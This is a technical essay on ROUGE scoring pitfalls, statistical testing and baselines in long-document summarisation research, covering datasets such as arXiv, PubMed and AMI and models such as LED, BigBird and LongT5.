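A ratio near 90% on these two datasets suggests the sentence-by-sentence version, and one near 60% suggests the whole-text version, though neither is proof. This doesn't carry over to other datasets. For example, if every reference and system summary is a single sentence, the two versions give the same score.

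This check helps explain a failed attempt to reproduce a result. In *Document-Level Abstractive Summarization*, Raposo, Raposo and Carmo (2022) trained LongT5, a transformer for long inputs, on arXiv with an input limit of 4,096 tokens. They had one GPU with 24 GiB of memory and used 5% of the dataset.

| LongT5 on arXiv, 4,096 tokens | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 44.87 | 18.54 | 40.97 |
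| Retrained | 39.55 | 13.13 | 21.74 |
| Difference | 5.32 | 5.41 | 19.23 |

They attribute the lower scores to the small subset and the small batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. This is plausible for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but it doesn't explain why ROUGE-L fell nearly four times as far. ROUGE-L is 91% of ROUGE-1 in the published scores but only 55% for the retrained model. At 91%, the retrained model's ROUGE-L would be about 36, five points below the published figure, which is in line with the drops in the other two scores. About 14 of the 19 points are therefore probably due to a difference in scoring.

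The same table gives a small version of PEGASUS a ROUGE-L of 22.50, where Zaheer and colleagues report 30.14 for what appears to be the same result. LongT5's published score is about 11 points higher than the 30.14, if both were computed sentence by sentence, but the table makes the lead look like 18.

SSN-DM is a less clear case. This extractive system works through a paper in segments and keeps a memory of what it has selected. In the PubMed results that Pang and colleagues compiled to compare with their Top-Down Transformer, most ROUGE-L scores are close to 42, but SSN-DM has 34.10. Its ROUGE-1 is only 0.24 points below Longformer's, and its ROUGE-2 is 0.77 points higher. A system that matches more word pairs than Longformer is unlikely to be nearly nine points worse at matching longer sequences, so the scoring probably differs here as well. However, the ratio of its ROUGE-L to its ROUGE-1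 is 73% on both PubMed and arXiv, which falls between the two usual values, so some other option or program may be responsible.

The table also almost certainly contains a copying error. It lists the same PEGASUS scores for PubMed and arXiv (44.21, 16.95 and 38.83), and two different test sets would hardly give three scores that match to two decimal places. According to Zaheer and colleagues, these are the arXiv scores, and the PubMed scores are 45.97, 20.15 and 41.34. The simplest Top-Down Transformer has a ROUGE-2 of 21.40 on PubMed, so its lead over PEGASUS is 1.25 points instead of the 4.45 the table implies, but the ranking doesn't change.

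Two papers may also use the same name for different systems. Zaheer and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 42.70 on arXiv for DANCER, a method that summarises a paper section by section, while Pang and colleagues report 45.01. Raposo and colleagues list the higher score under the name DANCER PEGASUS, so it belongs to a version that uses PEGASUS to write the summaries. Part of the difference may therefore come from the stronger writing model.

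Some errors can be spotted only because the scores are inconsistent with each other. Dong and colleagues used the TextRank algorithm to select important sentences before running BigBird. On PubMed, this lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.30 points and ROUGE-L by 4.79, yet ROUGE-2 rose by 9.62, from 18.18 to 27.80. A mistyped digit seems the more likely explanation, although matches in word pairs could in principle rise this much without a rise in single-word matches.

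Even a correctly copied score may not be the right baseline. Zaheer and colleagues re-evaluated PEGASUS on PubMed and got a ROUGE-1 of 44.53, which is 1.44 points below the originally reported 45.97. BigBird scored 46.32, so it leads the original result by 0.35 points and the new one by 1.79, about five times as much. On arXiv, the two PEGASUS results differ by only 0.36 points, so the choice matters less. Zaheer and colleagues give both results, so readers can compare BigBird with either. A paper that gives only the lower one makes its new model look better.

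### What a paper has to report

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE and found that most reported scores can't be reproduced because papers routinely omit important settings. The review also found that thousands of papers use nonstandard software with errors that produce incorrect scores. Few papers cite their software, so readers usually can't tell which scores are affected.

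For a score to be comparable with others, a paper needs to state:

- the ROUGE program, its version and the exact options, including stemming and stopword removal
- how the researchers cleaned both texts and split them into words
- whether the score is recall, precision or F1
- which version of ROUGE-L they used and how they split the summaries into sentences
- any minimum or maximum output length, and any cut to the summaries before scoring
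- the version of the test set and the number of documents in it, and for AMI the type of transcript
- which scores for other systems they copied and which they computed themselves

Two further settings matter less often. If a source has several references, Lin's script can average the scores or take the best one. Lin recommends the best score for translation and the average for summarisation, since a source can have several different but equally good summaries. The script weights all documents equally by default but can give longer texts more weight, and a paper should report any change from the default.

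The most reliable solution is to publish the summaries themselves. Anyone can then score two systems with the same program and options, regardless of how the original papers computed their results. The summaries take little space. At about 300 words each, those for the whole arXiv test set total roughly two million words. Readers can also compare the systems document by document, which a test of statistical significance requires.

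### Testing whether a small difference is due to chance

A system can lead because the documents in the test set happen to suit it. The risk is greatest on AMI, with its 20 test meetings. A suitable test compares the two systems on each meeting:

1. Score both systems on every meeting with the same program and options.
2. Subtract one score from the other to get 20 differences.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of these differences.
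4. Divide the standard deviation by √20, about 4.47, to get the standard error of the mean.
5. Add and subtract 2.09 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the mean difference is 1 point and the standard deviation is 3. The standard error is then 0.67 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so the higher-scoring system may have no real advantage. With the same mean and standard deviation on the 6,440 papers in the arXiv test set, the interval would run from 0.93 to 1.07.

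With this much variation, a true advantage has to be about 2 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a 1-point advantage as reliably would take more than 70 test meetings, over half of the 137 in the dataset. A non-significant result on AMI is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

Lin's script calculates confidence intervals by bootstrap resampling. It draws a new sample of documents from the test set, with repetition allowed, and averages their scores. By default it does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Each interval describes one system on its own, so comparing two of them is misleading. They can overlap even when one system is better on nearly every meeting. A better way to compare two systems is to resample the differences between their scores on each meeting. With only 20 meetings, this simple bootstrap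 tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow, by about 9% in the example above.

An exact test is also practical for such a small test set. If the two systems were equally good, each of the 20 differences could just as well have had the opposite sign. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign the signs, and a computer can go through them all in seconds. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. A simpler test counts wins and ignores their size. A system has to win on at least 15 of the 20 meetings for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05 (it is 0.041 for 15 wins and 0.115 for 14).

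All of these tests assume that the meetings are independent, which isn't quite true for AMI. Each team held several meetings, so a system that copes with one team's way of talking may score well on several test meetings. The 20 meetings then contain less information than 20 unrelated ones would. A cautious researcher can first average the differences within each team and then test the team averages, though that leaves even fewer data points.

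The tests also account only for variation from the choice of documents. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of the examples, can change its scores. On large test sets, this and other differences in setup may matter much more than sampling error. If ROUGE-1 has a standard deviation of 5 points across PubMed papers, the standard error for the test set is 0.06, yet the two PEGASUS results in Zaheer and colleagues' table differ by 1.44. AMI has both problems, because its training set is small as well as its test set. Researchers can train each system several times, average its scores for each meeting over the runs, and apply the test to those averages. They should also report how much the overall score varied between runs, because a one-point lead is weak evidence if retraining the same model changes its score by two points.

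## Whether a dataset requires reading the whole document

Even a correctly computed, statistically significant lead is not evidence of long-context modelling if a system can score well without most of the source. Researchers can check for this before crediting any model by measuring how the reference summaries relate to the sources and by scoring baselines that read little or nothing. CNN/DM clearly fails these checks, and on AMI a system can get most of the usual ROUGE-1 score without a transcript. PubMed and arXiv do better, but the evidence that their abstracts depend on the whole paper is weaker than it looks.

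### Four measures of a dataset

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures of how much a summary copies, called coverage and density. They go through the summary in order and mark the longest run of words, starting at each position, that also occurs in the source. Each run is a fragment, and the next search starts after it. Koh and colleagues use both measures, along with the compression ratio and a measure of position called uniformity:

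- Compression ratio = length of the source ÷ length of the reference
- Coverage = total length of the fragments ÷ length of the reference
- Density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ length of the reference
- Uniformity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀) ÷ ln 10, where p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of keywords in each tenth of the source

For uniformity, a program extracts the top 20 keywords from the reference, without stopwords, and records where they occur in the source.

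Suppose a 300-word source has the reference "the drug reduced pain in most patients and was safe". The source contains "the drug reduced" in one place and "pain in most patients" in another, but none of the last three words. The compression ratio is 300/10 = 30, coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven words appeared together in the source, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would rise to 49/10 = 4.9. Uniformity is 0 if all the keywords fall in the same tenth of the source, 0.30 if they are split equally between two tenths, and 1 if every tenth has the same number.

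Koh and colleagues report these averages:

| | CNN/DM | PubMed | arXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 14.8 | 16.6 | 41.2 | 18.7 |
| Coverage | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Density | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Uniformity | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.932 |

A high compression ratio means that the reference leaves out a lot, not that it draws on the whole source. An abstract that summarises only the introduction has the same ratio as one of equal length that covers every section. The survey's figure for arXiv is also higher than the ratio of average source length to average reference length, which is about 27. The survey averages the ratios of individual papers, so papers with very short references, perhaps including some that lost text in the conversion, push the figure up.

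Coverage counts single words, and a long document contains most common words somewhere, so coverage tends to rise with source length even if the summary writers copy no more. Density is a better measure of copying. The arXiv abstracts have high coverage but a density close to that of CNN/DM, so they use the papers' terms without repeating many long phrases. PubMed and GovReport references repeat longer passages, which favours extractive systems.

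Density also helps to detect leaked summaries. *Less is More* (2026) builds a new dataset from biomedical papers and excludes any whose abstract also appears in the body, since a model could copy it. A 208-token abstract that appears word for word in the source has a density of 208. If 3% of PubMed papers had such an abstract, they alone would bring the average to about 6, above the measured 5.6. Complete copies must therefore be rare in PubMed, though near-copies could be more common.

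### Where the important content is

Compression, coverage and density don't depend on position. In the example above, both fragments could come from the opening paragraph.

Journalists usually put the most newsworthy information first and the background later, a structure known as the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, annotators selected the most important sentences in 100 random CNN/DM articles. Nearly 60% of the selected sentences were in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and about 15% in the last.

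This is a tendency across many readers, who often disagree about what matters in a particular article. In another experiment from the same paper, annotators summarised 100 articles and highlighted the sentences they had used. On average, an article had 16.6 sentences. At least one annotator highlighted 5.4 of them, but three or more highlighted only 0.6. The last figure rose to 1.4 when the summaries had to answer three set questions. A single reference summary therefore reflects only one of several reasonable choices of content.

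Uniformity is meant to measure automatically where the summary's content appears in the document. Koh and colleagues expected truncation to do harm because uniformity is higher for long documents. But the metric counts every repetition of a keyword, so a term that appears in every section raises the value even if the abstract could be written from the introduction alone.

Uniformity can also be high even when keywords are strongly biased towards the beginning. If keywords were distributed like the important sentences in news, with 60%, 25% and 15% in the three thirds of the text, uniformity would be about 0.935, slightly higher than for GovReport.

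Length alone may explain part of the difference between news and papers. If 30 keyword occurrences fall at random in a short article, some tenths of the article will get more than others by chance, and the expected uniformity is about 0.93. With 300 occurrences in a long paper, it is about 0.99. This gap is larger than the one between CNN/DM and arXiv. Length can't be the full explanation, because the patents in BigPatent are little more than half as long as arXiv papers but have a higher uniformity, 0.922.

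Having annotators trace each sentence of a reference to its place in the source is slower, but it avoids the problem of repeated words.

### Baselines for news and chats

A baseline's score is easier to interpret than uniformity because it is on the same scale as the models' scores. The table compares simple baselines with the model that has the highest, or nearly the highest, ROUGE-1 in the same paper. The PubMed and arXiv scores come from *Extractive Summarization of Long Documents by Combining Global and Local Context* (Xiao and Carenini, 2019).

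| Dataset | Baseline | Baseline ROUGE-1 | Model ROUGE-1 | Difference | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | First three sentences | 40.24 | 40.99 | 0.75 | Gliwa and colleagues |
| PubMed | First 200 words | 35.63 | 44.85 | 9.22 | Xiao and Carenini |
| arXiv | First 200 words | 33.66 | 43.62 | 9.96 | Xiao and Carenini |
| SAMSum | Three longest messages | 32.46 | 45.41 | 12.95 | Gliwa and colleagues |
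| AMI | Random training summary | 43.24 | 53.02 | 9.78 | Zhu and colleagues |

On CNN/DM, it is hard to beat the lead baseline, which uses an article's first three sentences as the summary. Gliwa and colleagues tested seven models on the dataset, and only one, which selects sentences and then rewrites them, beat the baseline on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Of the 13 systems in *Neural Text Summarization*, eight beat it on ROUGE-1, by at most 1.35 points. The summaries from all 13 shared more words with the first three sentences than with the reference summaries. One extractive system scored 41.25 against the references and 78.68 against the first three sentences.

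A news summariser can score almost as well without the text as with it. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an experiment in which a summariser given only each sentence's position reached a ROUGE-1 of 40.08. The full model, which also had the text, scored 41.31.

News articles can have important content after the opening, even though the lead baseline is strong. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) found that neural systems relied too much on the opening and did worse on articles with important content further down. Training one extractive system first on articles with shuffled sentences improved it, and adding a training objective that rewarded spreading importance scores through the article improved it more. So models can learn to use content beyond the lead, but training on CNN/DM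 does little to encourage this.

Reading further can lower the score. *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* (2026) describes a 17-sentence cricket report whose reference summary paraphrases the opening, which announces when and where the match begins. With its position feature switched off, an extractive system chose three sentences near the end. Two were lists of players, which scored well because the system treated length and names as signs of importance.

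In SAMSum, the first three messages of a chat scored 31.40 as a summary, against 28.04 for three from the middle. Gliwa and colleagues had expected the first messages to do poorly because chats often begin with greetings, but people tended to combine the greeting with a question or some news. The three longest messages were the best selection, at 32.46. Every trained model beat that, so summarising even these short chats requires some processing of what people write.

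### Baselines for scientific papers

The opening of a scientific paper is a much worse summary than the opening of a news article. Xiao and Carenini found that their best models scored more than nine points higher than the opening on both PubMed and arXiv, and concluded that papers have less position bias than news.

In *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019) compared sentences from different positions in the document, always taking as many as the reference summary has. Their PubMed data is a separate set of 25,000 papers, so their scores can't be compared with those on the standard PubMed dataset.

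| ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM | PubMed (25,000 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sentences | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Middle sentences | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Last sentences | 23.5 | 39.1 |
| Random sentences | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Extractive oracle | 51.5 | 58.2 |

On PubMed, random sentences score higher than sentences from any fixed position, probably because they come from several sections of the paper. This is some evidence that the abstracts draw on more than one part of the paper. It also means that a system can score above 40 on these papers without identifying what is important. The ranking depends on the measure, since the last sentences score slightly higher than the random ones on ROUGE-2 (11.8 to 11.3).

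Neither result shows that a model needs the whole paper. A 200-word lead baseline covers only the start of the introduction, which often gives general background. The method and main finding may appear a page later, well within an input limit of 1,024 tokens. To test whether a model needs the rest of the paper, researchers have to compare its summaries when given the full introduction with its summaries when given the full paper.

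A lead baseline would have been useful in 2018, when Cohan and colleagues introduced the arXiv and PubMed datasets. They compared their neural model with older methods such as LexRank, which links sentences with similar words into a graph and selects the most central ones. LexRank needs no training on papers and abstracts.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank, PubMed | 39.19 | 13.89 | 34.59 |
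| Neural model, PubMed | 38.93 | 15.37 | 35.21 |
| LexRank, arXiv | 33.85 | 10.73 | 28.99 |
| Neural model, arXiv | 35.80 | 11.05 | 31.80 |

On PubMed, LexRank scored slightly higher than the new neural model on ROUGE-1 but lower on the other scores. Cohan and colleagues point out that copying sentences usually makes a high ROUGE score easier to get. On arXiv, LexRank's ROUGE-1 was only 0.19 points above that of the lead baseline in a later paper, which uses the first 200 words as the summary. The neural model was about two points above this baseline. A pointer network, which can generate new words or copy them from the source, scored 32.06, below the baseline. The ROUGE settings may differ between the two papers, but including the lead baseline would have made the early results look much less impressive.

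A lead baseline is still worth including because the datasets are still used to evaluate current models. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026), for example, tests language models on 300 papers sampled from them.

An extractive oracle approximates the highest score a system can reach by copying from the document. Xiao and Carenini build theirs greedily, adding whichever sentence raises ROUGE-1 most, and it scores 55.05 on PubMed and 53.88 on arXiv. Their best models close about half of the gap between the lead baseline and the oracle. However, oracle scores vary widely depending on what the oracle may copy. *Neural Text Summarization* lists an oracle for CNN/DM with a ROUGE-1 of 93.36, compared with 51.5 in Jung and colleagues' results. The higher-scoring oracle presumably copies fragments shorter than a sentence and puts them in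 the order of the reference, because its ROUGE-L is also 93.36.

### Local and whole-document context

Xiao and Carenini's model goes through a paper sentence by sentence and selects which ones to include in the summary. It can use representations of the sentence, the section it is in (local context) and the whole document (global context). Xiao and Carenini trained versions with and without the two kinds of context and tested them on all papers and on the longest ones.

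| ROUGE-1 | Sentence only | + local | + global | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, all | 44.29 | 44.85 | 44.06 | 44.81 |
| PubMed, over 6,000 words | 43.85 | 44.65 | 43.70 | 44.64 |
| arXiv, all | 42.91 | 43.57 | 42.90 | 43.58 |
| arXiv, over 9,000 words | 42.95 | 44.01 | 43.05 | 44.17 |

Local context improved the scores by 0.56 to 1.06 points. Global context never improved them significantly, even for the longest papers, which surprised Xiao and Carenini.

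Their model had looked like a success for long-context modelling because its advantage over an earlier extractive system grew with document length and was clearest for papers of at least 3,000 words. Without the ablation, a reader could easily have credited this pattern to the global context.

This result doesn't show that the rest of the paper is unnecessary. The model could still select sentences from anywhere, and the network that represents each sentence runs through the whole document in both directions, so even the sentence-only version had some information from outside the sentence. The global representation was also just a single vector, identical for every sentence in the paper, and a better one might have helped.

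The ablation suggests that a system can score well by finding useful sentences in different places without combining them. Long-context modelling includes both finding and combining information. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, labels its tasks by this distinction. "Full" tasks require a model to integrate evidence from several distant passages, and "partial" tasks mainly require it to locate the right passage. By this standard, extractive summarisation of papers seems closer to a partial task, at least as ROUGE measures it.

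### Copying old minutes on AMI

AMI has long transcripts and no strong lead baseline, so it might seem the best test of the five. The random training summary that Zhu and colleagues tried as a baseline suggests otherwise. The table compares it with their own model, HMNet, and with other baselines:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utterances | 35.13 | 6.26 | 13.17 |
| Extractive oracle | 39.49 | 9.65 | 13.20 |
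| Pointer network | 40.77 | 14.87 | 18.68 |
| Random training summary | 43.24 | 12.15 | 14.01 |
| HMNet | 53.02 | 18.57 | 24.85 |

The training summary's score is an average over 50 random draws. Its ROUGE-1 score is higher than those of the pointer network and the oracle, even though the oracle had access to the reference. On ICSI, another collection of meetings, the training summary scores 34.65, which is above the pointer network's 32.00 and almost equal to the oracle's 34.66.

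The meetings share a project and many of its keywords, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but the style of the minutes must matter too. A typical sentence from an HMNet summary is "The Industrial Designer gave a presentation of the functions of the remote." Suppose the reference contains this sentence, and compare it with two others:

- "The user interface designer gave a presentation of the buttons on the remote", an invented line from the minutes of another meeting, shares nine words with it and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.72.
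- "Everybody knows how a remote works", which the designer says in the transcript, shares two words with it and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.22.

The invented line gives the wrong speaker and the wrong subject, but it reads like meeting minutes. People in a meeting don't refer to themselves as "the Industrial Designer" or describe what they are doing as giving a presentation. An oracle that can only copy speech therefore misses much of the reference's vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues also found that the transcripts contain almost none of the four-word sequences in the references or in HMNet's summaries.

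The oracle here is also weaker than it could be, because it takes the 18 utterances with the highest individual ROUGE-1 scores, and these may all match the same part of the reference. Jung and colleagues instead chose sentences to maximise ROUGE-L, and their AMI oracle averages 32.0 over ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. That implies a ROUGE-1 of about 43 or 44, roughly level with the copied summary. Shang and colleagues use "oracle" for a different baseline, a random selection from the utterances that human annotators had extracted. Anyone who reports an oracle on AMI therefore has to say how they chose the utterances.

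Length makes an even bigger difference to simple baselines. Jung and colleagues took as many utterances from the start of each meeting as the reference has sentences, and got a ROUGE-1 of only 16.4. Utterances such as "okay" and "mm-hmm" count towards that number but match almost nothing in the reference. The random utterances in Zhu and colleagues' table score more than twice as high, probably because that baseline selects more words. A fair baseline should be about as long as the summaries it is compared with.

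ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 better distinguish systems that use the transcript from those that don't. The pointer network beats the copied summary on both. Zhu and colleagues also list a model that uses camera data and human topic labels. Its ROUGE-1 of 53.29 is slightly higher than HMNet's, but its ROUGE-2 of 13.51 is only 1.36 points above the copied summary's.

HMNet does seem to use the meeting transcript, which it processes in two stages. A word-level transformer encodes each turn separately as one vector, and a turn-level transformer then relates these vectors. For a transcript of 4,757 words split into 289 turns of equal length, this would need about 140 times fewer attention scores than full self-attention. The model also adds a vector for each speaker's role, such as project manager.

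When Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the model, ROUGE-1 fell as follows:

| Version | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Full HMNet | 53.0 |
| Without pretraining on news | 48.7 |
| Without role vectors | 47.8 |
| Without the turn-level transformer | 45.1 |

Without the turn-level transformer, HMNet scores less than two points higher than a copied summary. This is the best evidence here that relating distant parts of a source can raise a score, but it is far from conclusive, because there are only 20 test meetings and removing the transformer also affects how easily the model trains. Changing the minimum summary length moved ROUGE-1 on the test set between 50.35 and 53.11, a much smaller difference than the 7.9 points lost by removing the transformer.

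### Testing a model without the source

Without seeing a transcript, a model trained only on the 100 training references could learn which phrases occur most often, and would probably score higher than a randomly chosen training summary. HMNet's 9.8-point lead over the random summary may therefore overstate how much it gains from reading the transcript.

Designers of newer long-context benchmarks check directly whether a model needs the document to answer. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) requires that a model can solve a task when the context is short but not when it is missing. The first condition makes it more likely that a drop in performance on longer inputs is due to length. To check the second, the paper tested two small language models on the questions alone, and both failed.

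*MGAL* (2026) reports the same kind of test for question answering. The models' average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without the document, they could still answer some questions about well-known facts, such as the target year for a malaria goal, but one model, asked how many obstacles the document named, answered "many" instead of "two".

On AMI, the copied summary gets 82% of HMNet's ROUGE-1, whereas the models in *MGAL* keep 42% of their accuracy without the document. The comparison is loose because any two sets of minutes share words like "the" and "of", but it suggests that ROUGE-1 on AMI depends much less on the source than accuracy in *MGAL* does.

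For PubMed and arXiv, a random training abstract would be too weak a baseline because the papers cover so many subjects. A better test is to give the model only the title and ask for the abstract. A current language model may have seen the published abstract in training, which would also show up as a high score on this test.

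## Measuring what a longer input adds to the score

To measure how much a longer input adds to the score, researchers can train one model several times on the same papers and change only the input limit. If the score rises with the limit, the extra text is the most likely cause. Several groups ran this comparison, or something close to it, between 2020 and 2022. Longer inputs raised ROUGE-1 on scientific papers, often by two or three points, which is a small gain considering how much of an abstract's content the shorter inputs leave out.

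Below, 1K stands for 1,024 tokens, so 4K is 4,096 and 16K is 16,384.

### From 2,000 tokens to 16,000

The 2018 model of Cohan and colleagues took up to 2,000 tokens of a paper as input. One recurrent network encoded the paper's sections and a second combined them. For each word of the summary, the model weighted both the sections and the words in them. It scored more than three ROUGE-1 points higher than a pointer network on both arXiv and PubMed. In the example they print, the pointer network's summary mostly introduces the problem, while their model's summary also describes the method. This suggests that drawing on several sections helps, but because the comparison is between two designs, it doesn't show what a limit above 2,000 tokens would have added.

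Two years later, Beltagy and colleagues raised the limit to 16K with the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), a version of BART with sparse attention in its encoder. Each token attends to a window of 1,024 tokens around it and to the first token of the input, which attends to everything. At 16K, this takes about 17 million attention scores per table instead of 268 million. Information travels further with every layer, because a token's neighbours have already collected information from their own neighbours. After the large model's 12 layers, the windows reach across 12,288 tokens, and information can also pass between any two positions through the first token. The decoder, which writes the summary, attends to the whole encoded source. BART has position vectors for only 1,024 places, so Beltagy and colleagues filled the 16K places with 16 copies of them and did no further pretraining.

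BigBird, by Zaheer and colleagues, divides the source into blocks of 64 tokens and adds random connections between them. Each block attends to itself, its two neighbours, three random blocks and two global blocks that are connected to the entire input. A token therefore attends to about 512 others, however long the document is. The random links let information pass between any two tokens in a few steps. The large version starts from the weights of PEGASUS. BigBird can take 4,096 tokens, the limit Beltagy and colleagues list, but Zaheer and colleagues' settings for arXiv and PubMed have a maximum of 3,072.

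Guo and colleagues based LongT5 on T5, another pretrained transformer. Each token attends to 127 neighbours on either side and to one summary vector for every block of 16 tokens in the document. The model recomputes these vectors in each layer by summing the token vectors in a block and normalising the result. A 16K input has 1,024 blocks, so the model computes 1,279 attention scores per token instead of 16,384. The computation still grows quadratically with document length, because a longer document has more blocks, but the quadratic part is a sixteenth as large as in full self-attention.

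In the Top-Down Transformer of Pang and colleagues, eight layers with windows of 1,024 tokens first produce a vector for each token. The model then averages these vectors over fixed-length segments and applies full self-attention across the segments. In four more layers, every token attends to the segment vectors, which gives it information from the whole document. The earlier *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method, in which some layers also attend to a wider window after compressing its contents by a factor of four.

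### The gains from a higher limit

The table lists comparisons in which the same group trained the same model at two input length limits. The LongT5 scores are for the validation set, and the T5 scores are for a version with full self-attention.

| Model | Dataset | Input limit | ROUGE-1 | Gain | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | arXiv | 4K → 16K | 44.40 → 46.63 | 2.23 | Beltagy and colleagues |
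| LongT5 | arXiv | 4K → 16K | 45.66 → 48.21 | 2.55 | Guo and colleagues |
| LongT5 | PubMed | 4K → 16K | 48.47 → 50.12 | 1.65 | Guo and colleagues |
| T5 | arXiv | 1K → 4K | 38.53 → 45.86 | 7.33 | Guo and colleagues |
| T5 | PubMed | 1K → 4K | 43.34 → 48.94 | 5.60 | Guo and colleagues |

LED's ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also rose, by 1.68 and 2.07 points. The test sets are large enough to rule out the choice of papers as the cause, but most of these results come from a single training run each, so random variation in training may have contributed to the gains.

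BigBird also scores 46.63 ROUGE-1 on arXiv, with at most a quarter of LED's input. Something other than length therefore raised BigBird's score as much as the extra 12K tokens raised LED's. Beltagy and colleagues point to BigBird's pretraining for summarisation, which LED lacks.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining directly. T5 normally learns by filling in short gaps in a text. In the PEGASUS method, the gaps are whole sentences, chosen because they share the most words with the rest of the document, so filling them in resembles writing a summary. With a 4K-token input limit and everything else the same, switching to this method raised T5's ROUGE-1 by 1.19 points on arXiv and 0.88 on PubMed. That is about half of what LongT5 gained from a fourfold increase in input length.

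On arXiv and PubMed, raising the input limit improved scores more than increasing the model size. At a limit of 4K, going from 770 million to 3 billion parameters added 0.35 points on arXiv and 0.61 on PubMed. Raising the smaller model's limit to 16K instead added 2.64 and 1.60 points. On the patents in BigPatent, however, the larger model added 9.65 points and the longer input added 4.21, so a longer input doesn't always help more than a larger model on long documents.

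### How much content a short input leaves out

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, measured how much of the reference summary a truncated source could support. They took 700 papers from the arXiv test set and 100 reports from GovReport. For each sentence of the reference, annotators looked for the "leading" (presumably the first) source paragraph containing the idea needed to write it.

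On average, about 80% of the content came after the first 1K tokens, 40% after 4K and 20% after 8K. The second thousand tokens had more of it than the first, so a 1K limit cuts off the input just before one of the most useful parts of the document. In scientific papers, the second thousand may have more because introductions often start with background and only later state what the paper does.

Koh and colleagues then trained BART and PEGASUS at each limit, keeping the maximum output at 512 tokens. "Content lost" in the table is the share of reference content that lies beyond the limit.

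| Input limit | Content lost | BART, arXiv | PEGASUS, arXiv | BART, GovReport | PEGASUS, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 80% | 43.84 | 44.17 | 56.55 | 57.19 |
| 4K | 40% | 45.72 | 46.02 | 57.45 | 58.35 |
| 8K | 20% | 46.60 | 46.87 | 58.35 | 58.59 |

When the input limit rises from 1K to 8K tokens, the share of content available to the model rises from 20% to 80%, but BART's ROUGE-1 on arXiv rises by only 2.76 points, or 6%. The gains on GovReport are smaller still, though at least one of these scores is doubtful because BART at 8K and PEGASUS at 4K have identical ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, which suggests a copying error.

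The step from 1K to 4K also changes the type of attention, from full self-attention in the 1K models to Longformer's sparse attention in the others. This probably had little effect. In the LongT5 experiments, the sparse model scored only 0.12 points below T5 on arXiv and 0.27 below on PubMed when both had a 4K limit and similar pretraining.

These results also make it harder to explain why BigBird matched LED. When the same group trained both models at 4K, PEGASUS led BART by only 0.30 points on arXiv, so pretraining for summarisation may explain little of BigBird's 2.23-point lead over LED at 4K. Differences between research groups may explain more of it. The 4K version of BART that Koh and colleagues trained has essentially the same design as LED at 4K, yet it scored 1.32 points higher, which is more than half of LED's gain from 4K to 16K. Their 8K model also scored within 0.03 points of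 LED at 16K. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether increasing the input from 8K to 16K tokens added nothing or one group trained its model better. The ROUGE settings may differ too.

The gain from a longer input also depends on how well the model does with a short one. From 1K to 4K, T5 gained 7.33 points on arXiv and BART only 1.88. Their scores at 4K are nearly equal (45.86 and 45.72), so T5 gained more almost entirely because it scored lower at 1K. T5's tokeniser may fit less of a technical paper into 1K tokens. Guo and colleagues also had their models pick the most likely token at each step, whereas Koh and colleagues kept five candidate summaries in parallel, which often gives better results. Neither difference obviously explains a gap of more than five points that almost disappears at 4K. Someone who saw only the T5 result would think a longer input was about four times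 as valuable as the BART result suggests.

### Why the gains are so small

The three BART scores on arXiv lie almost exactly on a straight line, with each additional 10% of the reference content adding about 0.46 points. Extended in both directions, the line gives a score of 47.5 for a model with all of the content and 42.9 for a model with none of it. The line can't continue that far down, because a model with no information about a paper would hardly match its abstract so well. But it suggests that most of the score at 1K doesn't depend on having the ideas that the annotators traced.

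If the annotators recorded the first paragraph containing each idea, repetition of complete ideas within a paper can't explain why BART does so well with 20% of them. A finding that appears in both the introduction and the results would already count as available from the introduction on.

Partial repetition could explain it. Suppose the abstract of a clinical trial contains the sentence "the drug halved relapse rates", and the introduction says only that the trial tested whether the drug reduces relapse rates. The annotators would rightly trace the finding to the results section. But a model given only the introduction could output "the drug reduced relapse rates", which matches four of the five words and so loses only a fifth of the ROUGE-1 score, even though the finding was missing from the input.

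Abstracts also follow a predictable style. Phrases such as "in this paper we study" and "our results show" match many reference abstracts whatever the paper is about, as do articles and prepositions. A model trained on 200,000 papers learns these phrases, the usual length of an abstract and the vocabulary of each field, and it can identify the field from the title and first page. The title-only test suggested earlier would show how high a score this knowledge can produce.

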